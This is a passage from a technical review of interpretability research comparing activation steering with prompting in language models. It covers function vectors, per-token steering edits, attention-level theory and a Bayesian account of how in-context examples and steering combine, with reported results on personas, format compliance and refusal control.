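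Adding both function vectors at once worked better than adding either alone in three of the four models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely. They take this as evidence that the vectors carry complementary information. But in some of their control tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, which weakens this evidence because part of the gain comes from steering more strongly.

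Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from mismatched parts. In one combination, they used instruction prompts to choose the heads but recorded those heads' outputs on example prompts. This usually lost less accuracy than the reverse. They infer that the heads used for instructions also play a minor role with examples, while the heads used for examples are less useful for instructions.

The effects of individual heads are more mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads chosen with instructions raised the probability of the correct answer on examples by 0.37 percentage points, which is 25% of the 1.47-point rise from heads chosen with examples. Heads chosen with examples raised it on instructions by 0.19 points, which is 28% of the 0.67-point rise from heads chosen with instructions. When transferred, the heads chosen with instructions therefore had the larger absolute effect, but those chosen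 with examples had a slightly larger relative effect. This relative advantage was larger in the other three main models.

### How much two prompts share

The overlap depends on how researchers choose the heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but selected heads whose outputs the logit lens turns into a description of the task. For example, on questions about capital cities, one head produced "cities". On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads.

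The selection rule makes some overlap likely, because it picks heads that produce the same kinds of words under both prompts. Yang and colleagues got better evidence from a causal test. They took the heads' average outputs from one kind of prompt, scaled them and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. So the two kinds of prompt share a usable task signal. It accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so the separate heads that Davidson and colleagues found could also contribute.

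Even two sets of worked examples of the same relation can produce very different activations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared open-ended with multiple-choice examples of relations such as antonyms, and found that the two formats gave nearly perpendicular function vectors. The vectors also affected the format of the output. In Llama-3.1-70B, with "salty" as the word to complete, adding the antonym vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while adding the one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

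Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads whose outputs grouped prompts by relation rather than by format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from, but had almost no effect when the prompt didn't already contain the relation. So the most consistent representation of the task wasn't the one that did most to make the model perform it.

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues also found, in *The Geometry of Prompting*, that prompting methods with similar performance worked through different representational mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues caution that their own results cannot rule out a common task representation that function vectors fail to capture. Still, similar accuracy is poor evidence that two interventions produce the same internal state, even when both are prompts. Paraphrases of one question are likely to produce the closest match. An instruction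 and a set of examples may share part of the task signal but rely on many different attention heads.

A steering experiment that reports the distance between a steered state and a prompted state should therefore also report how far the prompted state lies from the state produced by an equally effective paraphrase. Comparisons between few-shot prompts and fine-tuning need the same baseline. But distance doesn't determine how much the output changes, since Quemy's equally long nudges changed it by very different amounts. A steered state could lie closer to the prompted state than the paraphrase's state does and still differ from it in a direction that changes the answer.

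## Editing activations to imitate a prompt

A difference-of-means vector reproduces a prompt's effect only on average. Two papers from 2026 examine how much more closely an edit can match that effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte trained edits to copy a prompt's effect on response tokens. Zhu and Zhu worked out when an edit to one existing token can replace an added prompt token.

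### A prompt's effect, token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte first had a model write a response under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic (to flatter the user and agree with them). They then ran that response through the model twice, once after the question with the instruction and once after the question alone. At a given layer, the prompt's effect on response token i is

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

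Both runs contain the same response, so the difference Δᵢ can't come from different wording. By definition, adding Δᵢ to the second run's states gives the first run's states exactly, so any prompt trivially counts as a form of activation steering. But Δᵢ depends on all the text so far, so the important question is whether a much simpler edit can replace it.

A constant steering vector could replace it if two assumptions held:

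1. The effect always lies along one direction, so Δᵢ = cᵢz for a single vector z.
2. The effect has the same size at every token, so cᵢ is constant (assuming it also keeps the same sign).

The second assumption is clearly false. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly changed the states of some response tokens and barely changed others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same unevenness with other traits and models. The effect was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could still turn towards or away from the trait. For example, a reply to someone who complains about commercialised holidays can start to agree or disagree at the beginning of a sentence, but rarely in the middle of a word.

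The effect was also uneven across layers. Δᵢ accumulates the prompt's effects up to a given layer, so Heyman and Vandeputte separately measured what each layer added. Layers where the instruction added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers where it had a broader effect. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, other researchers had already chosen the last layer with a large local effect, or the one just after it, for steering with a single vector.

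The first assumption does better, but it also fails for some instructions, as the results on formatting tasks show.

### Coefficients that vary by token

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction and let the coefficient vary:

steered hᵢ = hᵢ + α · ReLU(w·hᵢ + b) · z

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If b is −1, a token with w·hᵢ = 3 gets a coefficient of 2, and a token with w·hᵢ = 0.5 gets 0, so the edit does not change it. Training sets w, b and z, and the user can still adjust the overall strength, α.

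The formula calculates the coefficient from the token's own state. This is plausible because the token's query is a linear function of that state and helps determine how much the token takes from a prompt.

The single-layer version could copy a prompt completely only if the prompt had no further effect after the edited layer. In a real prompted run, every layer can attend to the prompt, so the all-layer version has a separate w, b and z at each layer.

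There are also two ways to train the edits. One tries to match the prompted states by minimising the squared distance between them and the edited states, at the edited layer and all later ones. The other tries to match only the output, by maximising the probability of the prompted response. In two of their three benchmarks, Heyman and Vandeputte also removed most of the responses in which the prompt had failed, so the edit learns mainly from the prompt's successes and has a chance to outperform it.

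### Results on personas and concepts

The persona test covered three traits: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. A judge model scored responses to 20 new questions per trait, both for the trait and for coherence, on scales of 0 to 100. Stronger steering usually buys more of the trait with less coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore adjusted α until each edit was as coherent as prompting, and then compared the trait scores:

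| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All the edits except difference of means were trained to match activations. Token-specific coefficients helped a lot when the edit changed only one layer. When every layer had its own vector, constant coefficients worked about as well. So an edit can produce prompt-like behaviour without token-specific coefficients, even though they are the part of the method that most resembles prompting.

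*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that compares ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question. Judge models rate each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives a zero overall. Prompting averaged 0.894. ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on responses to prompts, averaged 0.543, and difference of means averaged 0.239. In July 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, a co-author of *AxBench*, reported in *On representation steering* that newer steering methods had narrowed the gap but still lagged behind prompting.

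Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer edit outscored prompting on AxBench. On 500 concepts per model, the version trained to match activations scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075. But its advantage on the smaller model came from behaving differently from the prompt, with a much higher concept score (1.064 against 0.719) and a lower relevance score (1.427 against 1.760). The training responses also came from a stronger outside model rather than from Gemma under a prompt. The AxBench results are therefore good evidence about steering performance but weaker evidence that the edit imitates the model's own prompted behaviour.

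The ranking of methods also depends on implementation and on the goal. Sparse autoencoders, which split a state into learned features that can serve as steering vectors, did poorly in the original AxBench comparison. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought them close to AxBench's LoRA baseline by selecting and labelling the features with supervision. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that prompting and supervised fine-tuning beat steering at adding a concept but fail at removing one. It also reports that instruction-tuned models are harder to steer, so a weak steering result on a chat model may not carry over to its base model.

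### When matching the activations makes steering worse

IFEval tests instructions that a script can check, such as answering in JSON, avoiding commas or adding a title. Heyman and Vandeputte trained edits for 12 types of format instruction and measured how often four models complied. They gave the edited models the question without the instruction, and fixed α at 1. The table gives compliance in percent:

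| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant, one layer, matching outputs | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific, one layer, matching activations | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| Token-specific, one layer, matching outputs | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Token-specific, all layers, matching activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
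| Token-specific, all layers, matching outputs | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

With a single edited layer on Phi-3-mini, training the edit to match outputs gave more than twice the compliance of training it to match activations. For several instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte found that training had barely reduced the distance to the prompted states. They conclude that an edit along one direction can't capture what the prompt does in those cases, so the first assumption fails there. This fits the earlier experiments on pairs of prompts, where an affine map recovered behaviour that a shift had missed. An edit trained on outputs doesn't have to reproduce the prompted states, so it can produce the right format through other states.

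Five of the 12 instruction types take an argument that changes from request to request, such as the number of sections to write, and one fixed edit per type can't encode it. With those five types excluded, the all-layer edits trained on outputs beat prompting on three of the four models. Prompting stayed ahead on Gemma-2-9B, at 85.4% against 78.1%.

Combining the prompt with the edit usually worked best. On Phi-3-mini, adding the single-layer edit trained on outputs to the prompt raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8%, with a small loss of coherence. This could mean that the edit adds something the prompt lacks, or only that it strengthens what the prompt already does.

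All these tests used one instruction at a time. According to a summary of *Steer Like the LLM* for the ICML 2026 conference, the method can't yet replace full system prompts, which can contain many instructions at once.

### How close the edited states come

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the distance between edited and prompted states directly, running each method on responses that the prompted model had written:

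relative error = ‖Δᵢ(prompt) − Δᵢ(edit)‖ / ‖Δᵢ(prompt)‖

Here Δᵢ(edit) is the total change that the edit has caused up to that layer. A perfect copy scores 0 and an unsteered model scores 1. The baseline is the same error calculated between different instructions for the same trait. Comparing the two shows whether an edit lies closer to the prompt than an equivalent prompt does.

The all-layer, token-specific edit trained on activations provides the best evidence that steering can produce the same internal state as a prompt, at least on text that the prompted model wrote. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the edit's error was clearly below that of equivalent prompts from layer 10 onwards, and other models and traits showed similar trends.

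Averaging may explain part of the result. The training data pooled responses to five instructions for each trait. Suppose each instruction shifts the state by a shared amount plus an unrelated deviation with a typical length of s. Two instructions then produce states about 1.4s apart, but an edit that reproduced only the shared shift would be about s away from each of them. The edit would be closer to each prompt's state than an equivalent prompt is, without copying anything specific to one prompt.

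Constant vectors at a single layer did much worse. At that layer, their error rose above 1, so the steered states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered ones were. This can happen even if the vector points in exactly the right direction. If the prompt moves one token's state by 4 units and another's by 0.5, and the vector moves both by 2, the relative errors are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75.

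The error then fell below 1 in later layers. A constant vector added at layer 16 shifted every token's activation by the same amount, but by layer 26 its effects had begun to resemble the prompt's, large at some tokens and small at others. Comparing states only at the injection layer would therefore underestimate how similar the two methods become.

An edit can closely match the prompted states without showing how the prompt produces them. The constant and token-specific all-layer edits both came close to those states, yet their learned vectors at the same layer had low cosine similarity with each other. Training adjusts each layer's vector partly to suit the layers above it, so many different sets of vectors can produce nearly the same states. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying what a prompt does at one layer by replacing its effect at that layer alone and leaving the rest of the run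 prompted.

### Merging a prompt token into an existing token

Heyman and Vandeputte's edits act directly on the response tokens, whereas a prompt affects those tokens through attention. Zhu and Zhu asked whether changing a token already in the context could have the same effect on later tokens.

In one attention head, a later token with query q attends to the context tokens. Before normalization, each context token j has weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where kⱼ is its key and d is the key dimension. The head's output is the weighted average of the values uⱼ. Prompting adds a token p after the last input token t, while steering instead adds a vector r to the state of t. The two outputs are equal if the steered token's weight is the sum of the weights of t and p, and its value is the weighted average of their values.

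Suppose t has weight 1 and value 0, and p has weight 3 and value 4. Together they have weight 4 and an average value of (1×0 + 3×4)/4 = 3. If the rest of the context has weight 4 and an average value of 1, the output with the prompt is (4×3 + 4×1)/8 = 2. A single token with weight 4 and value 3 in their place gives the same output.

Suppose another response token has a query that gives t weight 3 and p weight 1. The weighted average of the pair's values is then 1, but the merged token's value is still 3, because values don't depend on the query. Even if the merged token still has the correct weight of 4 and the rest of the context is unchanged, the output is 2 instead of the 1 produced with the prompt.

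To achieve the match at one query, r must set the value and the weight at the same time. The value is straightforward. Moving the state of t a fraction a_p/(a_t + a_p) of the way towards the state of p, three quarters in the example, gives the right average because W_V, the matrix that turns states into values, is linear. But this also changes the key, and usually leaves the token with the wrong weight. Correcting the weight requires a direction z that changes the key's match with the query but leaves the value alone:

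W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h)·(W_K z) ≠ 0

W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and h is the state of the later token. Zhu and Zhu prove that if such a z exists, this edit gives an exact match:

r = [a_p/(a_t + a_p)] (h_p − h_t) + sz

The number s is chosen to raise the score of t by log((a_t + a_p)/a_t), which is log 4, or about 1.39, in the example. The condition is probably easy to meet in a large model. W_V might map a state of 4,096 numbers to a value of 128 numbers, so at least 3,968 dimensions of the state have no effect on the value. z only has to be one direction among these that affects the query's score.

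The same r also works for some other queries. The match survives any change in the query that is at right angles to two vectors: the difference between the two original keys, Δk = k_p − k_t, and the change that steering makes to the key, W_K r. With keys of length 128, this leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can move freely. For all other queries, Zhu and Zhu bound the distance between the two outputs:

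error ≤ D(2‖Δk‖ + ‖W_K r‖)ρ / (4√d)

D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and ρ is the distance from the new query to the nearest query in the matching set. The error therefore grows at most linearly with ρ and never exceeds D.

Longer prompts are harder to match because each extra prompt token or steered token can add another key direction that the query must not move along. With a few hundred prompt tokens, those directions could cover all 128 dimensions, and the theorem would then guarantee a match only for the original query. Steering more tokens doesn't help, since they all receive the same r.

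The theorem covers one head in one layer, holds every other state fixed, and leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions. A real layer has many heads that read the same edited state, and each may need a different r. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads in which either head can be matched alone but no single r matches both. In another example, the two heads' errors cancel when their outputs are added, so the layer's total matches although the heads don't. The edit also changes the states that later layers receive, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that an edited model and a prompted one match across the whole network.

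Researchers tested the geometry in a real model, OLMo 3 7B, with normalisation and position encoding included. They fitted a vector to match the prompted attention output for one query, then moved the query away. The error was very small inside the set of queries where the theory predicted a match, and grew with distance from that set. Adding more prompt tokens or steering more tokens generally made the error larger, as the theory suggests.

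The fitted vectors also had a positive cosine similarity with ordinary difference-of-means vectors for safety at every layer tested. The paper's main text describes the two as highly correlated, while its appendix describes only partial alignment. But a difference-of-means vector isn't built to satisfy the matching conditions, and it stays the same when the prompt, context or query changes.

### What brief steering keeps

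If an edited input token can influence later tokens through attention, it may not be necessary to steer every generated token. This was the motivation for Zhu and Zhu's experiments with steering only one or five tokens. They also calculated how much stronger a brief edit needs to be. If attention weights barely change, adding βr to one token has about the same effect on a head's output as adding λr to a group that includes it when

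β = λ × (total attention weight of the group) / (attention weight of the one token)

Suppose two tokens receive 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention. Steering only the first with strength β = 4λ matches the effect of steering both with strength λ. Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token with weakly steering 128 tokens in OLMo 3 7B. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the lowest average error.

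The strength that best matches constant steering may not produce the best behaviour, because a perfect match would also reproduce the damage that constant steering does to other abilities. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose strengths by testing control and ability together. The control tasks were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. The measure of ability was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, or on the maths problems. On OLMo 3 7B, extending a short period of steering to the whole response made refusals only modestly more frequent and lowered accuracy further.

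Across the four models, prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while brief steering gave stronger control over refusals and over writing the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency. The comparison probably favours steering somewhat, because Zhu and Zhu tuned the steering layer and strength on 50 examples but used one short fixed prompt per task, such as "Respond with clearly positive sentiment."

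Unlike constant steering, brief steering ends before the later tokens, so it can affect them only through attention and the text already generated. Its effect can therefore vary from token to token, as a prompt's does. Zhu and Zhu measured attention outputs and behaviour but not the hidden states of later tokens, so it is unknown whether the two effects vary in the same places. An experimenter could find out by running the model on a fixed response after a briefly steered input and calculating Heyman and Vandeputte's relative error.

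### When a constant vector is a poor substitute

A prompt's effect can vary between inputs as well as between tokens. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun built a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 from 250 questions, each paired with an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. On 500 other questions per dataset, the vectors made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

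Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector represents neither pair well.

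The other property is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations:

d′ = (distance between the group means along the vector) / (typical spread within a group)

The vectors had smaller effects, and shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on more questions, where agreement was low or the groups overlapped. A classifier could often still separate the groups along another direction, so the model's states did differ between the two behaviours in these datasets, but the difference of means captured that difference poorly.

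Braun then varied the training prompts, adding instructions, five worked examples or both, with or without the final answer. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no prompt type was clearly best. Vectors from different prompt types also tended to work or fail on the same datasets, although their effects on individual questions often differed.

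Instructions without a final answer produced very consistent activation differences. For most datasets, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. These vectors didn't steer more reliably, although Braun's first predictor implies that they should have. Directional agreement predicts which behaviours are easy to steer when the prompt format stays the same, but it seems less useful for choosing between formats. This may be because an instruction's wording adds a shared shift that raises the agreement without affecting the answer. Across the prompt types, steering moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, so a vector can be very stable across training samples but unreliable on individual inputs.

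## In-context examples and steering as changes to one belief

A constant steering vector pushes some answers in the wrong direction, but its average effect may still combine simply with a prompt's effect. Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues give a single formula for both effects in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

The view that in-context examples and steering change the same belief builds on a Bayesian account of in-context learning. On this account, pretraining teaches a model many latent concepts, which are hidden variables that could explain a text, such as the speaker's personality. The model's belief in a concept is the probability it gives that concept after reading the prompt. Its answer averages all the concepts' predictions, weighted by belief. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for a concept, while steering changes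 the concept's prior, its probability before any evidence.

### Deriving the formula

Let c be one concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and c′ its complement, which covers every other way of answering. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule in log-odds is a sum of prior and evidence:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so log-odds of 0 mean 50%.

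Suppose the prompt contains N examples, all with answers that fit the persona. Earlier studies of long prompts found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the number of examples, so later examples add less evidence against c′. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues therefore let the n-th example add about A/n^α. The total evidence from N examples is then roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α), instead of growing in proportion to N.

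The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a hidden state as a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions. If a linear classifier can read the log-odds of c from the state, adding m times the concept's direction raises them by an amount proportional to m, whatever else the state contains. The full formula is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

| Symbol | Meaning |
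| --- | --- |
| b | Log-odds with no examples and no steering |
| γ | Log-odds that the first example adds |
| α | How quickly examples lose value: at 0 they all count equally, and near 1 the later ones add almost nothing |
| m | Steering coefficient |
| a | Log-odds that one unit of steering adds |

(Here α is an exponent, not the steering coefficient as in earlier formulas.)

The term am does not depend on N or the prompt, so it has the same effect as a change in b. The word "prior" is partly a label, since a fixed piece of extra evidence would also add a constant. But the formula does rule out steering acting like k additional examples, because its contribution would then be γ(N + k)^(1−α) − γN^(1−α), which shrinks as N grows.

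### An exchange rate between examples and steering

Suppose the log-odds start at −6, N examples add 1.5√N, and one unit of steering adds 2. The probability of the in-character answer is then:

| Steering | 0 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| One unit | 2% | 27% | 56% | 88% |
| Two units | 12% | 73% | 90% | 98% |

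Without steering, it takes 16 examples to reach 50%. With one unit, it takes about 7, so the first unit of steering is worth about 9 examples. The second unit saves only about 5 more, because the early examples are the most valuable ones. In general, the log-odds reach zero at

N* = [−(b + am) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The effects of in-context examples and steering add up in log-odds but not in probability. One unit of steering raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples and by 41 points with eight. A small change in steering or context can therefore suddenly switch a model's behaviour. The log-odds change smoothly, and the jump comes from converting them to a probability.

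The exchange rate between examples and steering holds at only one point. Sixteen examples without steering and seven with one unit of steering both give about 50%. If each prompt then gets nine more examples, the unsteered model reaches 82% and the steered one 88%. So even if the formula is exactly right, steering can't replace a fixed set of examples once more are added.

### Tests on personas and flipped labels

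The main tests covered five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 "Yes" or "No" questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector at the layer where it worked best (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random sets of examples for each combination of context length and steering coefficient.

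They then fitted the four parameters to 725 of these averages for each model and persona. To test the formula, they left out about three neighbouring steering coefficients at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 in Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B and at 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was also 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

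These numbers are impressive for a four-parameter formula, but the test is easier than it sounds, because most of the held-out coefficients lay between ones used in the fit and many of the measured probabilities sit on a plateau near 100%. The crossover N* is harder to predict, and its correlation was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. Fitting the rival formula, in which steering acts like extra examples, to the same data would also be useful.

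The formula also worked outside the personas. In one task, the examples paired financial sentences with flipped sentiment labels, and the model had to label new sentences the same way. It needed many more examples for this than for the personas, but the correlation was still 0.96. The correlation was 0.87 for openness, a trait the model already tends to show.

Additivity fails when steering is strong. In Llama, the log-odds rose roughly linearly for coefficients between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. At much larger coefficients, positive or negative, the average probability of the in-character answer moved to 50%, even after very long prompts. A term that only adds to the log-odds would push it towards 0% or 100%. Xu and colleagues found that strong control makes outputs less coherent, which they attribute mainly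 to states leaving the region from which the model can generate valid text. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### Could the vector be a bias towards one word?

Additivity in log-odds alone is not evidence of belief, because a logit bias on "Yes" also shifts the log-odds by a constant. Steering does the same in the toy model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

But a plain word bias can't explain the persona results under moderate steering. "Yes" is the in-character answer to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a strong bias towards either word would bring the average to about 50% and no further. The vectors could take the average well above 50%, so they must have changed how the later layers used the statement. The results for very strong steering are more ambiguous, because an average of 50% could mean that the model is undecided on every question or that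 it gives the same answer to all of them.

### Averages and individual questions

The derivation implies that steering adds the same amount to the log-odds on every input. The fits can't confirm this because they use averages over 100 prompts, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than raw data. Braun found that steering vectors lowered the probability of the desired answer on about a third of questions, which suggests that the shift is far from constant.

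*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more systematic departure in Gemma-3-4B-PT. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, already had more probability. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer are 1 on one question and −1 on another. A shift in the prior might move them to 1.5 and −0.5, but the reported pattern is more like 1.5 and −1.5. This doesn't refute the persona results, which came from a different model and a different kind of vector, but it shows that a fixed vector need not act like a fixed shift in the prior.

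*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) later used the formula to compare ways of shaping what a model learns in training. It describes prompting and steering as "orthogonal routes" to the same log-odds, and similarly restricts the formula to a local regime where both change the outputs predictably.

### Equal answers that respond differently to new evidence

A Bayesian belief has a strength as well as a current value. If one ideal observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40, both predict heads with probability 50%. After four more heads, the first predicts 75% and the second 54%.

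Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether steered beliefs are as strong as beliefs from examples. They gave models a record of 16 coin tosses and added a steering vector at the record's last few tokens only. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for records with mostly heads and records with mostly tails. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, adding it changed the prediction for the next toss about as much as a real difference between records did, and in one configuration more. After 16 further tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of the real difference. A neutral passage of the same length left the vector's effect in place, so the reduction came from the new evidence.

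Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model works out the amount of evidence behind an answer each time from the text it attends to, rather than storing it, and a steered belief has no text behind it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the effect of steering lasted longer than that of the real records. This may be because three quarters of that model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, but Li and colleagues could test only one model of this type.

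In the persona experiments, the vector acted throughout the processing of the prompt. When Li and colleagues applied a vector in the same way, it behaved like an offset to the log-odds that new tosses couldn't remove, but the offset was constant only in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3.8-27B it grew as tosses arrived. In Qwen3-8B the vector left the current prediction unchanged, then shifted it once new tosses came in and made the model much less responsive to them. The clean separation into prior and evidence may therefore depend on the model.

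The Bayesian account of prompting has its own difficulty, because models can respond differently to the same evidence in a different format. A list of 64 coin tosses and a statement of how many were heads contain the same evidence about the coin. But when Li and colleagues matched the two formats on the model's current estimate and then added 16 tosses, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far with one format as with the other in five of six models. The parameters γ and α therefore probably depend on how a prompt presents its evidence, as well as on how much it contains.

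### What the hidden states would have to show

Everything in the persona fits comes from answer probabilities. The derivation assumes that the probability of the in-character answer equals the belief in the persona, so "belief" in these fits is another name for the log-odds of the answer. A correlation of 0.98 establishes an output match along one concept, and two runs with the same log-odds could have very different states. (In general, a steered state doesn't match the state from any prompt exactly.)

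To test whether the internal states match, an experimenter could take matched pairs from the exchange rate between examples and steering, such as 16 examples without steering and seven with one unit, and record the hidden states on the same final question. If the states are the same, the distance between them should be no larger than the distance between the states for two different sets of 16 examples. The experimenter could also check whether the two states have the same effect on later layers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers a method for this. Its experiments fit linear probes (simple classifiers or regressions on hidden states) to unsteered activations, edit the belief at one layer, and then use the same probes, without refitting them, to check whether the predictions implied by the new belief appear in later layers.

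In one exploratory experiment on a psychopathy persona in Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with different numbers of examples. The vectors got longer with more examples, but their cosine similarity with the vector from a prompt without examples dropped suddenly after a single example. They also steered the model less effectively when rescaled to the same length. These results count against a single shared belief direction, because moving further along one direction would lengthen the vectors without changing where they point. However, the experiment covers only one persona and doesn't compare steered states with prompted ones.

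*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) made that comparison for function vectors. It used prompts with correct worked examples and prompts with the same answers shuffled, for one task in a Qwen model and another in a Llama model. Shih and colleagues copied the correct prompt's last-token states into the shuffled run, from a chosen layer onwards, and used the resulting gain as their reference. Copying the state at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of this gain. The steering vectors gave 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change that correct examples caused at that layer. When scaled down to that typical length, they had very little effect. The researchers had chosen settings where steering worked well, so the mismatch isn't due to a failed vector.

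Other work by overlapping groups of researchers does find belief-like information in hidden states. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from activations recorded on the story before any question was asked. Distances between emotions in a map of the ratings correlated at 0.92 with those in a map of the activations. This correlation measures how closely the geometry of the model's states matches that of its own answers, and does not compare steering with prompting. Steering towards sadness also raised ratings of anger, so a vector can move several beliefs at once.

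A test with two answers is also poorly suited to detecting unnatural states. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers and found that the states for different averages lie along a curve. They then used a difference-of-means vector to move states for an average of 300 halfway towards those for 700. The model's predictions centred on 500, as intended, but were much more spread out than after a real list with that average, because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve in the middle. A yes-or-no probability would have missed this error because it doesn't measure the spread of predictions.

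Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues use belief to describe both behaviour and hidden states, but leave open how a model implements the updates. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, go further and call the patterns in activations and outputs "two images of the same underlying structure". Their evidence is that steering along the curve of natural states moved a model's answer through the days of the week in order, while ordinary steering along a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. Their stronger claim therefore rests on edits that keep to natural states, a constraint that the additive vectors in the persona experiments don't have. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) also leaves open whether adding a vector is fully equivalent to the computation that examples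 produce.

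## Steered states that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a fixed vector to a model's activations almost surely produces states that no prompt can produce in the unmodified model. The proof rules out an exact match but does not establish how close a prompt can come to the steered state.

### Different prompts give different states

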